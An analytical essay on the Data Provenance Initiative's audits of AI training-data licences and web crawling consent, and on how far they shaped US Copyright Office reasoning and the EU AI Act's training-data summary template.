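# The Data Provenance Initiative's influence on AI copyright and training-data transparency policy

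## What did the Initiative's audits measure, and what did they find?

The Data Provenance Initiative is a collective of volunteer researchers in law and machine learning who trace where AI training data came from and on what terms people may use it. They use "data provenance" to mean a record of a dataset's sources, makers, licences and conditions of use. The Initiative published its first audit in October 2023, and people have since cited its figures in debates over copyright, web scraping and what AI developers should disclose.

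Shayne Longpre and Robert Mahari led that first audit as graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*. The article covered the study's publication in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024. It is fair to call the Initiative an MIT project in origin, but less so in its later years. The MIT Media Lab's undated project page, *Data Provenance for AI*, lists both men and three colleagues as past members of the lab and describes an effort across many institutions. The Mozilla Foundation hosts slides from an early talk that put the group at 40 to 50 or more contributors.

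Training data can lose its source and licence records as people reuse it. One team scrapes some text, another adds questions and answers to a sample of it, a third bundles the result with hundreds of other datasets, and someone else uploads the bundle to a sharing site, sometimes under a new licence. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), who reported the first audit in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, blame the effort of crediting every layer and copyright lawsuits, which discourage developers from disclosing their sources. One of their examples is WizardCoder, a code-writing model released for commercial use although its makers had apparently trained it on OpenAI output that carried a ban on commercial use. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, adds that a company unable to trace its data may also breach the EU's AI Act.

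Understanding the audits requires some background in copyright law. Copyright gives authors control over copying, and anyone who scrapes a text makes a copy. In the United States, the usual defence is fair use, under which a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The EU has no fair use defence, but it has an exception for text and data mining. The exception covers works that the developer can lawfully access, though rights holders can opt out of commercial mining by reserving their rights.

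Website owners set rules for crawlers in robots.txt files and terms of service. A robots.txt file lists which pages each named crawler may visit, but a crawler can ignore it. Terms of service are written in ordinary prose and may bind visitors as a contract. They can draw distinctions that robots.txt cannot, such as allowing search engines but forbidding AI training, though software has trouble interpreting them. The audits do not determine whether either one is a legally valid opt-out.

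### The 2023 licence audit

The first audit covered data for fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller, selected dataset. The team chose 44 widely used collections, which contained 1,858 datasets, and tried to determine which licence each dataset's creators had given it.

Annotators first gathered every licence reported for a dataset on the hosting sites and in the collection itself. They then searched for a licence that the authors had attached to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and recorded its type, or "unspecified" if they found none. Next they sorted the licences by what a developer needs to know: whether they allow commercial use, require credit to the source, and require derivatives to carry the same licence. Where several licences applied, they used the strictest one to choose the category. Finally, they noted the text's sources and creators, because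 practitioners had told them that they also weigh these when judging the risk of using a dataset.

The comparison with three hosting sites came out as follows.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site gives no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site's category matches the auditors' | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site's category is too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The paper's abstract summarizes this as "license omission of 70%+ and error rates of 50%+". The omission figure accurately describes what a visitor to the sites sees, but it overstates how often the sites left out an existing licence, because the auditors found no licence for 570 of the datasets, about 31%. On Hugging Face, 1,289 listings gave no licence. The auditors found a licence for 894 of those datasets, 48% of the total, and none for the other 395.

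Mahari and colleagues never define their "50%+" error figure. It probably refers to the datasets whose licence category the auditors changed, which made up 46 to 65% depending on the site. But most of those changes filled in a blank. On Hugging Face the auditors changed 1,203 entries, and only 309 of them, or 17% of all the datasets, had named a licence of the wrong category. The figure could instead refer only to listings that named a licence. On Hugging Face, 54% of those 569 listings were wrong, compared with 33% on GitHub and 14% on Papers with Code, so "50%+" would describe only one of the three sites. MIT News's statement that about half of the datasets carried information with errors is correct only if a blank counts as an error.

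For a developer, the worst mistake is a listing that permits commercial use when the dataset's creators forbade it. The auditors found 122 such datasets on Hugging Face (about 7%), 58 on GitHub and 7 on Papers with Code. The figures in the table's "too permissive" row are much higher because they also include restricted datasets with no licence listed, and datasets labelled for commercial use for which the auditors found no licence. The auditors suspect that uploaders often mistook a licence on the code for a licence on the data.

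So the sites are a poor guide to dataset licences, though more through silence than through false permission. That still matters for policy. Stella Biderman, who runs the research group EleutherAI, told MIT News that many proposed policies assume people can correctly identify the licences on data, and that the audit shows they can't. (MIT News describes her as uninvolved in the study. She had commented on the paper, and later advised on the Initiative's next one.)

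The audit also found that licence restrictions were becoming more common. Non-commercial or academic-only licences covered 61% of the datasets from 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Part of this increase is probably due to how the auditors classified datasets of text generated by OpenAI's models, which made up many of the new datasets. They treated OpenAI's ban on building competing models as a non-commercial licence, though they acknowledged that the ban may not bind third parties.

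Mahari and colleagues are clear about other limits. They collected licences as the authors reported them, and they don't offer the results as legal advice. They also assume that a dataset's creators had rights to license in the first place. A team that writes questions about newspaper articles may own the questions, but its licence settles nothing about the articles. (The paper argues separately that fair use is less likely to cover datasets made specifically for training.)

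### The 2024 consent audit

The next study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined the websites that were the sources of three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Mozilla's Data Futures Lab helped fund the study.

The team drew two samples. To capture the largest sources, it ranked the web domains in each of three training sets by their number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) and took the top 2,000 from each, which gave 3,950 domains after duplicates were removed. To sample the rest of the web, it drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million found in all three sets. The two samples together make up the "14,000 web domains" in the abstract.

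To find out when sites introduced restrictions, the researchers collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They graded robots.txt files on a scale from no file at all to a ban on the entire site. The headline figures count a site as "restricted" only if its robots.txt bans at least one of these seven organisations from the entire site: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the terms of service into categories. The team checked its results against human readings of 100 sites, and on the question of crawling and AI it scored 0.89 for precision and recall, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

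Robots.txt files restricted at least 28% of the most critical sources in C4 and about 5% of all C4 tokens, and terms of service restricted 45% of C4. These three figures, all from the abstract, get most of the attention.

An invented corpus of 1 million tokens shows how all three percentages can be true at once. The largest sites hold 80,000 of the tokens, and all other sites hold 920,000. Robots.txt bans cover 28% of the largest sites' tokens (22,400) and 3% of the rest (27,600), for a total of 50,000 tokens, or 5% of the corpus. The 28% and the 5% describe the same bans on the same day, but with different denominators. Sites holding 450,000 tokens, or 45% of the corpus, have restrictions in their terms of service. Most of those sites have left their robots.txt open, but some have restrictions in both places, so adding 45% to 5% would count some tokens twice.

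The 28% figure is evidence about large, actively maintained sites, especially news sites. Across the three sets' largest sources, nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites were under a full ban in April 2024, up from 3% a year before. Bans varied by company, so the 28% does not apply to each one. Among C4's largest sources, bans on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of tokens, those on Google's AI crawler 9.8% and those on Meta's 4.1%. The body of the paper is less exact than the abstract, giving a range of 20 to 33% across the three sets, up from under 3% a year earlier.

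"Consent in Crisis" estimates that robots.txt fully restricts 5.0% of the tokens in C4, give or take 1.5 points. This is the right figure for claims about the whole training set. It was about 1% in mid-2023, so most of the restrictions are recent.

I would put much less weight on the 45% were it not for its size, and even the size is uncertain.

The body of the paper puts the share at 43.2%, plus or minus 15.2 points, so the true value could be anywhere from 28 to 58%. Terms-of-service restrictions on crawling grew by 26 to 53% in relative terms over the year, so roughly two thirds or more of them already existed in 2023. Clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. The 45% figure is therefore good evidence that many sites restrict copying in some form, but not that 45% of the web has refused AI training.

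The three percentages describe what a developer would have to leave out if it collected the same sites again and followed their restrictions. They don't measure data already lost, because C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019 and a ban that a newspaper adopted in 2023 removes nothing from existing copies.

The audit records the restrictions websites request, but it doesn't test whether crawlers obey them. Longpre and colleagues mention press reports that several AI companies bypassed robots.txt, and they note that most crawlers ignore terms of service, but they collected no compliance data themselves.

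The evidence is an incomplete record of what website operators and content owners want. The person who runs a website often doesn't own its content. A forum, for example, can bar or admit crawlers to posts that belong to its users. Some operators want to protect copyright, while others care about privacy or hope to sell the data. Many also make mistakes in their robots.txt files. On 4.5% of websites, the file barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic says are not its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that the company runs. The Wayback Machine lacks snapshots for some months, and the random sample may lean towards better-known sites because a domain had to appear in all three training sets. The paper takes no position on whether a site without restrictions had consented.

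The team also compared the purposes of C4's largest sources with those of 1,000 conversations sampled from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The comparison is relevant to fair use, which depends partly on market effect. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens, but fewer than 1% of the queries concerned news, while over 30% asked for creative writing. Longpre and colleagues warn against treating this mismatch as a stronger case for fair use, even though it might suggest that chatbots don't compete directly with many of their sources. Their caution is justified because WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a site for programmers and may not be typical, and an answer can draw on news reporting even when the question isn't about news.

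A later audit extended the work from text to speech and video. It followed datasets over time and recorded their sources, use restrictions, and the languages and regions they represent. It also found that datasets with permissive licences often contain material under more restrictive terms.

### Four degrees of influence

By August 2024 the researchers were approaching regulators about their results, MIT News reported. Plenty of research groups do that, and a meeting with a regulator is weak evidence of influence. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

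- The Initiative's own submission, in which its members put their evidence before an official body. This shows what they wanted officials to know.
- A citation by others. Someone found a figure useful, possibly for a conclusion that the Initiative does not share.
- An acknowledged contribution to a proposal, where the drafters name the Initiative or its members among the people who helped.
- A visible effect on an official text or decision, where some wording or step in the reasoning depends on an audit. A footnote in an official report falls short of this if the argument would stand without it.

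## How has the US Copyright Office used the audits?

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, opened an inquiry into copyright and AI. It asked how developers collect and use copyrighted works, how fair use applies to training, and whether licensing could work. It received more than 10,000 comments. The inquiry led to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which covers training. By then the Office had received a comment from the Initiative's members and another from a research group that cited the 2023 licence audit. The 2024 consent audit had also come out.

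### The Initiative's own comment

*Comment to U.S Copyright Office on Data Provenance and Copyright* (Mahari, Longpre and colleagues, 2023) discusses "supervised" datasets, which people create solely to train models, mainly for fine-tuning and for alignment (adjusting a model to human preferences). An example would be several thousand questions with answers written by annotators. The fair use debate had mostly overlooked these datasets, though scholars had argued at length about raw data, such as scraped and repurposed web pages.

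Mahari and colleagues conclude that fair use probably doesn't cover the annotations, labels and curated comments in supervised datasets, so a developer who trains on them needs a valid licence. They reason that written annotations are probably original enough for copyright, so the dataset's creators probably hold rights in it. Training on the dataset involves copying it, which requires either a licence or a fair use defence. The defence has some force for raw web text, since a reporter writes an article for readers and the developer puts it to a different use. But the creators of a supervised dataset made it for training, and the developer uses it for the same purpose.

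Here they cited the licence audit. If the licences listed for public datasets are often imprecise, wrong or missing, developers may be taking on liability of unknown size. An empty licence field doesn't grant permission, and a developer who trusts a wrong listing in good faith can still infringe. They proposed a modest remedy, a tool that might serve as a starting point for licence transparency. This was probably the Data Provenance Explorer, a website the team launched with the audit to summarise a dataset's sources, creators and licences.

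The argument is stronger for a dataset of carefully written answers than for some others. Copyright protects original expression, so a column of one-word labels may get little or no protection. US law also requires a human author, which weakens the argument for the many newer datasets of text generated by OpenAI's models. Developers who use those datasets have more reason to worry about contract claims under OpenAI's terms of service than about copyright.

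The contrast with raw data is also too sharp, because raw data can fail the same-purpose test too. Following a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, the U.S. Copyright Office reasons that training is rarely an end in itself, and that courts should look at what the finished model is for. Songs aren't recorded as training data, but if a developer trains an audio model on them to produce new songs, the Office considers the use modestly transformative at best, because the new songs are for the same market and the same listeners. (A transformative use has a new purpose or character, which favours fair use.) A Delaware court went further in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), rejecting fair use for a legal search tool whose maker had trained it on another company's case summaries.

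The reasoning could also help a developer who uses a supervised dataset. Suppose linguists label sentences to study grammar, and a company later uses the labels to train a medical chatbot. The company could argue that its ultimate purpose was different. It would probably still lose, since the linguists made the labels for training and the company trained on them, but the outcome is less certain than Mahari and colleagues suggest when they call the two purposes "identical".

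The comment usefully classifies data by why people created it. Much of the debate relies on stages of training instead, and the Office warns that labels such as "pre-training" and "fine-tuning" don't fully convey what a particular round of training is for.

### The Knowing Machines comment

Dincer, Schultz and Buschek (2023) had already brought the licence audit to the Office's attention in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*, dated 30 October 2023, two days before the Initiative's own comment. Knowing Machines studies how people build training datasets, and all three held posts at New York University's law school.

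They cited the audit's omission rates of over 72% and error rates above 50% to support their own finding that licensing metadata is often missing, incomplete or misapplied. They concluded that policymakers shouldn't assume that licensing large datasets would be easy. They wanted the Office to base its recommendations on empirical work and to push for funding for tools for investigating datasets.

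The 72% figure applies only to GitHub, and the error rate is stated as loosely here as in the audit's abstract. A bigger problem with the inference is that the audit covered licences that dataset creators attach to whole datasets. A developer who finds one missing can ask the creators, which is tedious but a different task from finding the owners of every work in a web-scale collection.

Dincer and colleagues' own examination of LAION-5B supports their doubts about easy licensing better than the audit does. LAION-5B is a collection of 5.85 billion image entries that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Each entry has a licence field, but in 99.7% of entries it holds no licensing information. The remaining 0.3%, roughly 17.5 million images, supposedly carry Creative Commons licences, which nobody verified.

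### What the Office cited

The Office released Part 3 in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version", after inquiries from Congress and interest from others. It promised a final version soon and expected no substantive changes to the analysis or conclusions. The report doesn't bind courts, which decide fair use case by case.

The Office cites the Initiative or its members in six notes in the first 103 pages, which include the entire fair use analysis. Only one of the six notes refers to an audit.

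| Note | Work cited | Point it supports | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 61 (p. 12) | An earlier paper led by Longpre, on choosing pre-training data | Older texts can weaken a model on modern language tasks, and other sources may contain toxic content | The Office's |
| 245 (p. 43) | The Initiative's comment | Models need a broad range of content, which helps to justify copying | Some commenters' |
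| 301 (p. 54) | The Initiative's comment | Most raw data comes from published works, which slightly favours fair use | Some commenters' |
| 364 (p. 63) | The Initiative's comment | Unlicensed use of datasets made for AI training would probably harm their market | The Office's |
| 412 (pp. 72–73) | The 2024 consent audit | Unlicensed training could reduce access to information online | The Office's |

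The Longpre paper cited in notes 60 and 61 is about how the age, quality and toxicity of training text affect a model. It does not cover licences or consent, so counting mentions of Longpre's name overstates the audits' role.

The Office's most important citation of the Initiative is in note 364, in its discussion of the fourth fair use factor, market effect. The harms it considers there are lost sales, dilution of the market by AI output, and lost licensing income. Under lost sales, the Office describes a thriving industry that makes datasets to improve models. It says widespread unlicensed use of such a dataset "would likely cause market harm" if the dataset is copyrightable and aimed mainly or only at AI training. It cites three comments in support, and the Initiative's is the first.

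This is close to the Initiative's conclusion, but the Office reached it through a different factor. Mahari and colleagues emphasised that the creator and the developer share a purpose, while the Office looked at who the customers are. For example, a firm might pay lawyers to write 10,000 model answers and sell the set to AI companies. Unlike a novelist, who could still sell to readers, the firm has no other buyers, so it loses a sale to each company that copies the set without paying.

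The market argument avoids the difficulty over a model's ultimate purpose, but it applies less well to the datasets in the licence audit. Those datasets were public, and many creators gave theirs away, so they had no sales to lose. However, a creator who forbids commercial use might still hope to sell commercial licences.

It is hard to tell how much of the passage is due to the Initiative. The Office's phrase "primarily or solely targeted at AI training" resembles the comment's definition of a supervised dataset, but the Office also cites two other comments for the same point. Further commenters had also separated fine-tuning from earlier training. Katherine Lee and colleagues, for instance, told the Office that a fine-tuned model might need a different fair use analysis from its base model. The Office took a legal argument from the Initiative here and used none of the audit's figures.

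The citations in notes 245 and 301 favour developers. The Office did not treat the Initiative as an opponent of all unlicensed training, and it had no reason to do so.

### The consent audit in note 412

The Office cites an audit only once, at the end of its discussion of the fourth fair use factor, under public benefits. Some courts ask whether a use benefits the public in ways that matter to copyright, such as encouraging new expression. OpenAI told the Office that generative AI would foster human creativity, and several commenters said that limits on training data would make models more biased and less accurate. The Office also quotes Meta's argument in a lawsuit that its models help bring potentially life-saving services to market. Publishers and artists answered that unlicensed training would make it harder to earn a living from new work. Others pointed to products such as Adobe's image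 generator Firefly as evidence that licensed data could deliver the same benefits.

After listing comments about licensed products, the Office adds that unlicensed training could also reduce access to information online. In note 412, it supports this point by citing "Consent in Crisis," which reports a rise in website settings that restrict crawling and predicts "further decreases in the open web" if site owners get no better protection against unwanted training. The Office does not quote any of the paper's percentages.

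The audit supports part of this. It shows a steep rise in restrictions after mid-2023, and the crawlers it tracked included those of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which people use for research and preservation. But a robots.txt ban doesn't stop anyone from opening a page in a browser. Ordinary readers would lose access only if publishers also added paywalls or logins, or took material down. The audit raises concerns about a less open web, but it measured only restrictions on crawlers and reuse.

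The Office then found "strong claims to public benefits on both sides". It could not conclude that unlicensed training offers copyright-related benefits, beyond those it had already considered, that would change the fair use balance. Its warning of significant potential market harm is based on lost sales, dilution and licensing. None of the chapter's conclusions depends on the sentence about the audit.

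### Where the audits are missing

The Office's discussion of opt-outs doesn't mention the consent audit, which is more surprising because the Office knew of it. On pages 101 to 103, the Office relies on comments from 2023 to describe a dispute over whether copyright owners can realistically refuse AI training. OpenAI said that site owners had broadly embraced the option of blocking its crawler through robots.txt. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, objected that robots.txt works only if crawlers respect it, and that using it would also shut out search engines. The National Writers Union said that technical flags are too difficult for some creative workers.

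The audit had evidence on each of these claims except whether crawlers obey the bans. Bans on OpenAI's crawlers covered about a quarter of the tokens from C4's largest sources, but all the bans it counted covered only about 5% of C4 as a whole, so "broadly embraced" is a reasonable description of large sites but not of the whole web. Ban rates also differed between companies, which shows that many sites ban some crawlers and admit others. A site can therefore refuse AI training and still appear in search results, unless one crawler serves both purposes. Some sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't use and left its actual crawler unblocked, which supports the writers' complaint.

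On page 52, the Office notes a suggestion that ignoring an opt-out might count against a developer's fair use defence, citing comments from three law professors and the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group. The audit could have shown how common such opt-outs had become, but not who ignored them.

The Office does not mention the licence audit in its discussion of voluntary licensing on pages 85 to 95, which draws on comments from companies and rights holders, press reports of deals, and developers' descriptions of their own products. Most of that discussion concerns whether developers can buy rights to books, music and pictures, which the audit barely covers. But the audit would have been useful where the Office accepts that some AI systems have trained only on licensed or public-domain works. It gives a reason to check such claims, because a dataset's listed licence can be more permissive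 than the one its creators chose.

In Part 3, the Office hardly discusses transparency requirements, the subject closest to the Initiative's work. It says in a note on the EU's AI Act that it will discuss them in Part 4.

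## Did the audits shape the rules on disclosing training data?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and include those behind ChatGPT. Open-source models are not exempt. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027.

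According to Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, the summary is meant for parties with a legitimate interest in enforcing their rights under EU law, including copyright holders. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) explain in *Sufficiently detailed* that copyright holders need the summary to learn what a developer collected. Without knowing that, they can't check whether it met the two conditions of the EU's text and data mining exception, lawful access and no opt-out.

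The phrase "sufficiently detailed" leaves a lot to whoever writes the template. The recital rules out both a summary as vague as "text from the public web" and a list of a billion web addresses. It calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", lists the main data collections and takes account of trade secrets. It doesn't specify how big a collection must be to count as a main one, how many websites a provider must name, or whether the provider must reveal who licensed data to it and on what terms. These questions were still open in the summer of 2024.

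### The proposal that names the licence audit

Warso and Keller work at Open Future, a European think tank, and Gahntz worked at the Mozilla Foundation. They published a complete draft of the template in June 2024, before the AI Office had opened its consultation. In the first footnote, they list the earlier work that the draft builds on, which consists of the 2023 licence audit and three general formats for documenting datasets. They also thank 14 people for feedback, including Longpre.

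This is the clearest documented link between the Initiative and the EU rule, and it counts as an acknowledged contribution to a proposal. The evidence is limited, though, because Warso and colleagues don't say what Longpre suggested or which fields, if any, they took from the audit, and they use none of its figures. Any field that appears in both the audit and the proposal may well have come from one of the three documentation formats, which already covered matters such as a dataset's creators, annotators, languages and collection methods.

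That year, Initiative members Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) also asked regulators to set and enforce minimum provenance standards for major developers, in the position paper *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*. They wanted records that software could search and combine, that outsiders could check, and that would still credit the original sources after someone repackaged the data. Because disclosure can invite a lawsuit, they suggested that lawmakers consider legal protection for companies that disclose. They said a company with a compelling business reason for secrecy should at least publish aggregate statistics.

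The Initiative's method is accurate but, as the paper acknowledges, it depends on expert labour and so covers relatively few datasets. This is a good argument for requiring developers to disclose their training data, because they know what they trained on, while the Initiative's annotators have to reconstruct a dataset's history from the outside.

Neither this paper nor the policy brief based on it was a proposal for the EU template. The paper describes the EU duty as a summary of copyright-protected training data, but the final Act requires a summary covering all training content. The brief, *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI*, repeats the call for common standards and mentions a US bill and a UN recommendation, but not the AI Act.

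### What survived in the Commission's template

The European Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Office had received more than 430 responses to its consultation, and then comments from 111 stakeholders. The table compares the template with the June 2024 proposal and with what the Initiative records for a dataset. Marked entries instead show what the Initiative's position paper recommends that others record.

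| Item | The Initiative | Open Future and Mozilla | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name and original sources | Name and link for every dataset | Name and link for large public datasets; private ones only if publicly known |
| Creators | Yes | Owners or curators of each dataset | No field |
| Licences | Licence of each dataset | For data from third parties, the source, the licence and whether it is exclusive | Whether the provider bought licences, and for which types of data |
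| Scraped websites | Sources of a dataset's text | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data | Top 10% of domains by amount scraped; for small firms, 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
| Opt-outs | Creators' consent and restrictions (position paper) | Policies for respecting opt-outs | Measures taken, opt-out protocols honoured, crawlers' names and behaviour |
| Dates | Creation, collection and release (position paper) | Date range for each source | Latest date overall; period of any scraping |
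| Mix of data | Size of each dataset (position paper) | Each dataset's share of the total | Three very broad size ranges for each type of data |
| Human labelling | Who made the data, and how (position paper) | How annotators were recruited and their work checked | Short narrative description |

The Commission also left out the proposal's questions about ethical review, the legal basis for using personal data, and the detailed methods of filtering.

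The EU AI Act explains most of what survived more simply than the audits do. Recital 107 suggests listing the main datasets and describing the other sources in prose. The questions about opt-outs follow from Article 53(1)(c), which separately requires providers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

Neither the article nor the recital mentions a list of domains. The proposal did, and the Commission went further. A large provider that scraped 10 million domains has to name 1 million of them, compared with 500,000 or 100,000 under the proposal. But it isn't clear that the Initiative influenced this. The licence audit doesn't rank domains by size, and the consent audit, which does, came out a month after the proposal.

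The Commission's largest cuts were to the information at the core of the licence audit, namely who made a dataset and under what licence. It justifies the light treatment of commercially licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders are parties to the contracts. That makes sense for a publisher that signed a deal, but less so for a freelance writer whose publisher sold the archive. For public datasets, the template includes a warning that data that is free to download may still be subject to rights, and that some licences prohibit training. The Initiative documented a similar problem in 2023, yet the template has no field for the licence. Readers have to look for it on the hosting sites, where the audit found that many licence listings were blank or wrong.

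The size threshold would also keep most of the audited datasets out of sight. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. Suppose a provider trains on public text datasets totalling 1 trillion tokens. It must name any dataset of more than 30 billion. A fine-tuning set of 50,000 questions and answers, at 500 tokens each, comes to 25 million tokens, or 0.0025% of the total, so a general description is enough. (A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and becomes the provider of the result reports only the data it added, and small datasets can cross the threshold there.)

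The domain list also has a gap, because it covers only websites that the provider scraped itself or paid someone to scrape. Common Crawl's archives count as public datasets, so a provider that takes its web text from there can name Common Crawl and list no domains. Nor can a photographer use the template to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data. The Commission considers that a list of individual works would go beyond the summary the Act requires. It recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders who ask about a domain that isn't on the list.

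### Shared wording and missing credit

Matching fields are weaker evidence of influence than shared wording, and weak evidence in general, since anyone designing such a form would think of some of them. The wording does overlap in places. Warso and colleagues wrote that their draft tries to "strike a balance between serving" various interests "in a meaningful way while respecting the rights of all parties concerned". The European Commission uses the same phrases, in the same order, to describe its own template. It attributes the balance to recital 107, which mentions trade secrets but contains none of those phrases.

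Both documents also say disclosure would help researchers "critically evaluate the implications and limitations" of AI, and they list much the same interests beyond copyright: data protection, research, non-discrimination, cultural diversity, competition and consumer rights. The Commission's drafters probably worked from the proposal, or from a consultation response that reused its language.

The Initiative's work could plausibly have reached the Commission through Open Future and Mozilla, but it is much harder to find anything from the audits that did. The sentence about balance could have been written without the audits. The one about researchers comes from a passage that cites two other papers led by Longpre that are not audits, one on how training data affects models and one on legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems.

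The Commission's notice doesn't credit the Initiative, Open Future or Mozilla. That alone proves little, because the notice doesn't name anyone who responded to the consultation. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the Senate Judiciary Committee didn't cite the Initiative in their 2024 analyses of AB 2013, the state's disclosure bill, or in their joint background paper of December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*.

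### What providers have published

In January 2026, half a year after the template's release, hardly anyone had filled it in. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages. They found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

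To grade the five documents, the researchers broke the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points, weighted by importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted toward a transparency score, and checks on accessibility and comprehension counted toward a usefulness score. One researcher scored the documents and another reviewed the scores, and they recorded no disagreements.

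| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The four high scorers show that a developer can complete the template properly, at least if it is willing to be open. Phi-4's marks may be unfair to Microsoft, which never labelled the document as an AI Act summary. The model also predates August 2025, so its summary isn't due until 2027.

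A good grade reflects the quality of the document, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the provider left something out. Providers with little to report can also earn a good grade more easily. Bria AI, for example, says it trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The grades don't measure legal compliance either, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory in order to reward extra detail.

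The overall percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The paper describes each one as the average of the section scores, but the published figures don't match. For usefulness, SmolLM3's section scores average 70%, but its published overall score is 86%. Bielik's average 83%, but its published score is 71%. Plain averages would therefore reverse their order. Weighting of the sections probably explains the difference.

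Mozilla funded the assessment, and Gahntz had co-written the 2024 proposal, so two of the parties involved had already argued for detailed disclosure. However, the assessment used the Commission's template as its standard rather than their own. The paper doesn't cite the Initiative, but the researchers' experience supports the position paper's request for structured records. Because the template allows free narrative, providers filled it in so differently that the researchers had trouble comparing the results.

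Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The typical grade was a C for transparency and somewhat lower for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers. Website owners need those names to block the crawlers in robots.txt.

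Because of these omissions, the summaries published by August didn't give researchers enough information to start repeating the consent audit on a commercial model. The Initiative could study C4 because its contents are public. If researchers had a list of domains, or even knew which version of Common Crawl was used, they could do something similar for the data behind ChatGPT or Claude.

The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covered 80 summaries by autumn 2026, 64 of them graded. Small and open developers still do best. One summary from the French company Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. That count is preliminary, and a few of the gaps may be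 lawful because models built on the same base can sometimes share a summary.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but kept the August date for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's notice, the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether the provider used a particular work.

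Just before the deadline, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office was likely to begin with priorities such as safety and security, so summaries may not be its first priority. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, now reports that the office is investigating compliance with the summary rule as well. The lab warns in its tracker that non-compliance risks fines, but it reports none so far.

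## How have the findings been used in disputes over scraping and licensing?

The New York Times and the technology site 404 Media reported on the consent audit within days of its release in July 2024. The Times reported that, across the three training sets combined, robots.txt files restricted 5% of all the data and 25% of the data from the highest-quality sources. Longpre told the Times that researchers, academics and non-commercial groups would lose access along with the AI companies. He also discussed the study with IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, and with Mozilla.

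Mozilla's *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web* leads with the warning that site owners who want to keep AI companies out also shut out public-interest researchers, archivists and independent developers. Common Crawl's archive, for example, supplies both AI companies and academics, so a site that bans its crawler disappears from future crawls for both. Common Crawl says that its crawler strictly honours robots.txt, and that the archive lets small organisations compete with large ones that can afford to collect their own data. People who depend on a crawler that honours robots.txt therefore lose more from a ban than a company that ignores it or can pay for a licence. The audit supports the warning about access, but it didn't count the research projects that suffered.

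### Publishers and advocates of open knowledge

Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, cites the audit by name and gives the same two figures as the Times. Both figures are correct, although "25% of the most critical data sources" means a quarter of the text from those websites and could be misread as a quarter of the websites. The association overstates the restrictions when it calls this material "off-limits to AI", because many of these sites banned some AI crawlers and allowed others.

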